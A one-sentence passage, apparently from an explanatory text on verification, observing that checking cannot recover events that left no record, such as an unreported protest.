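Nor can checking recover events that left no record, such as a protest that no newspaper covered.
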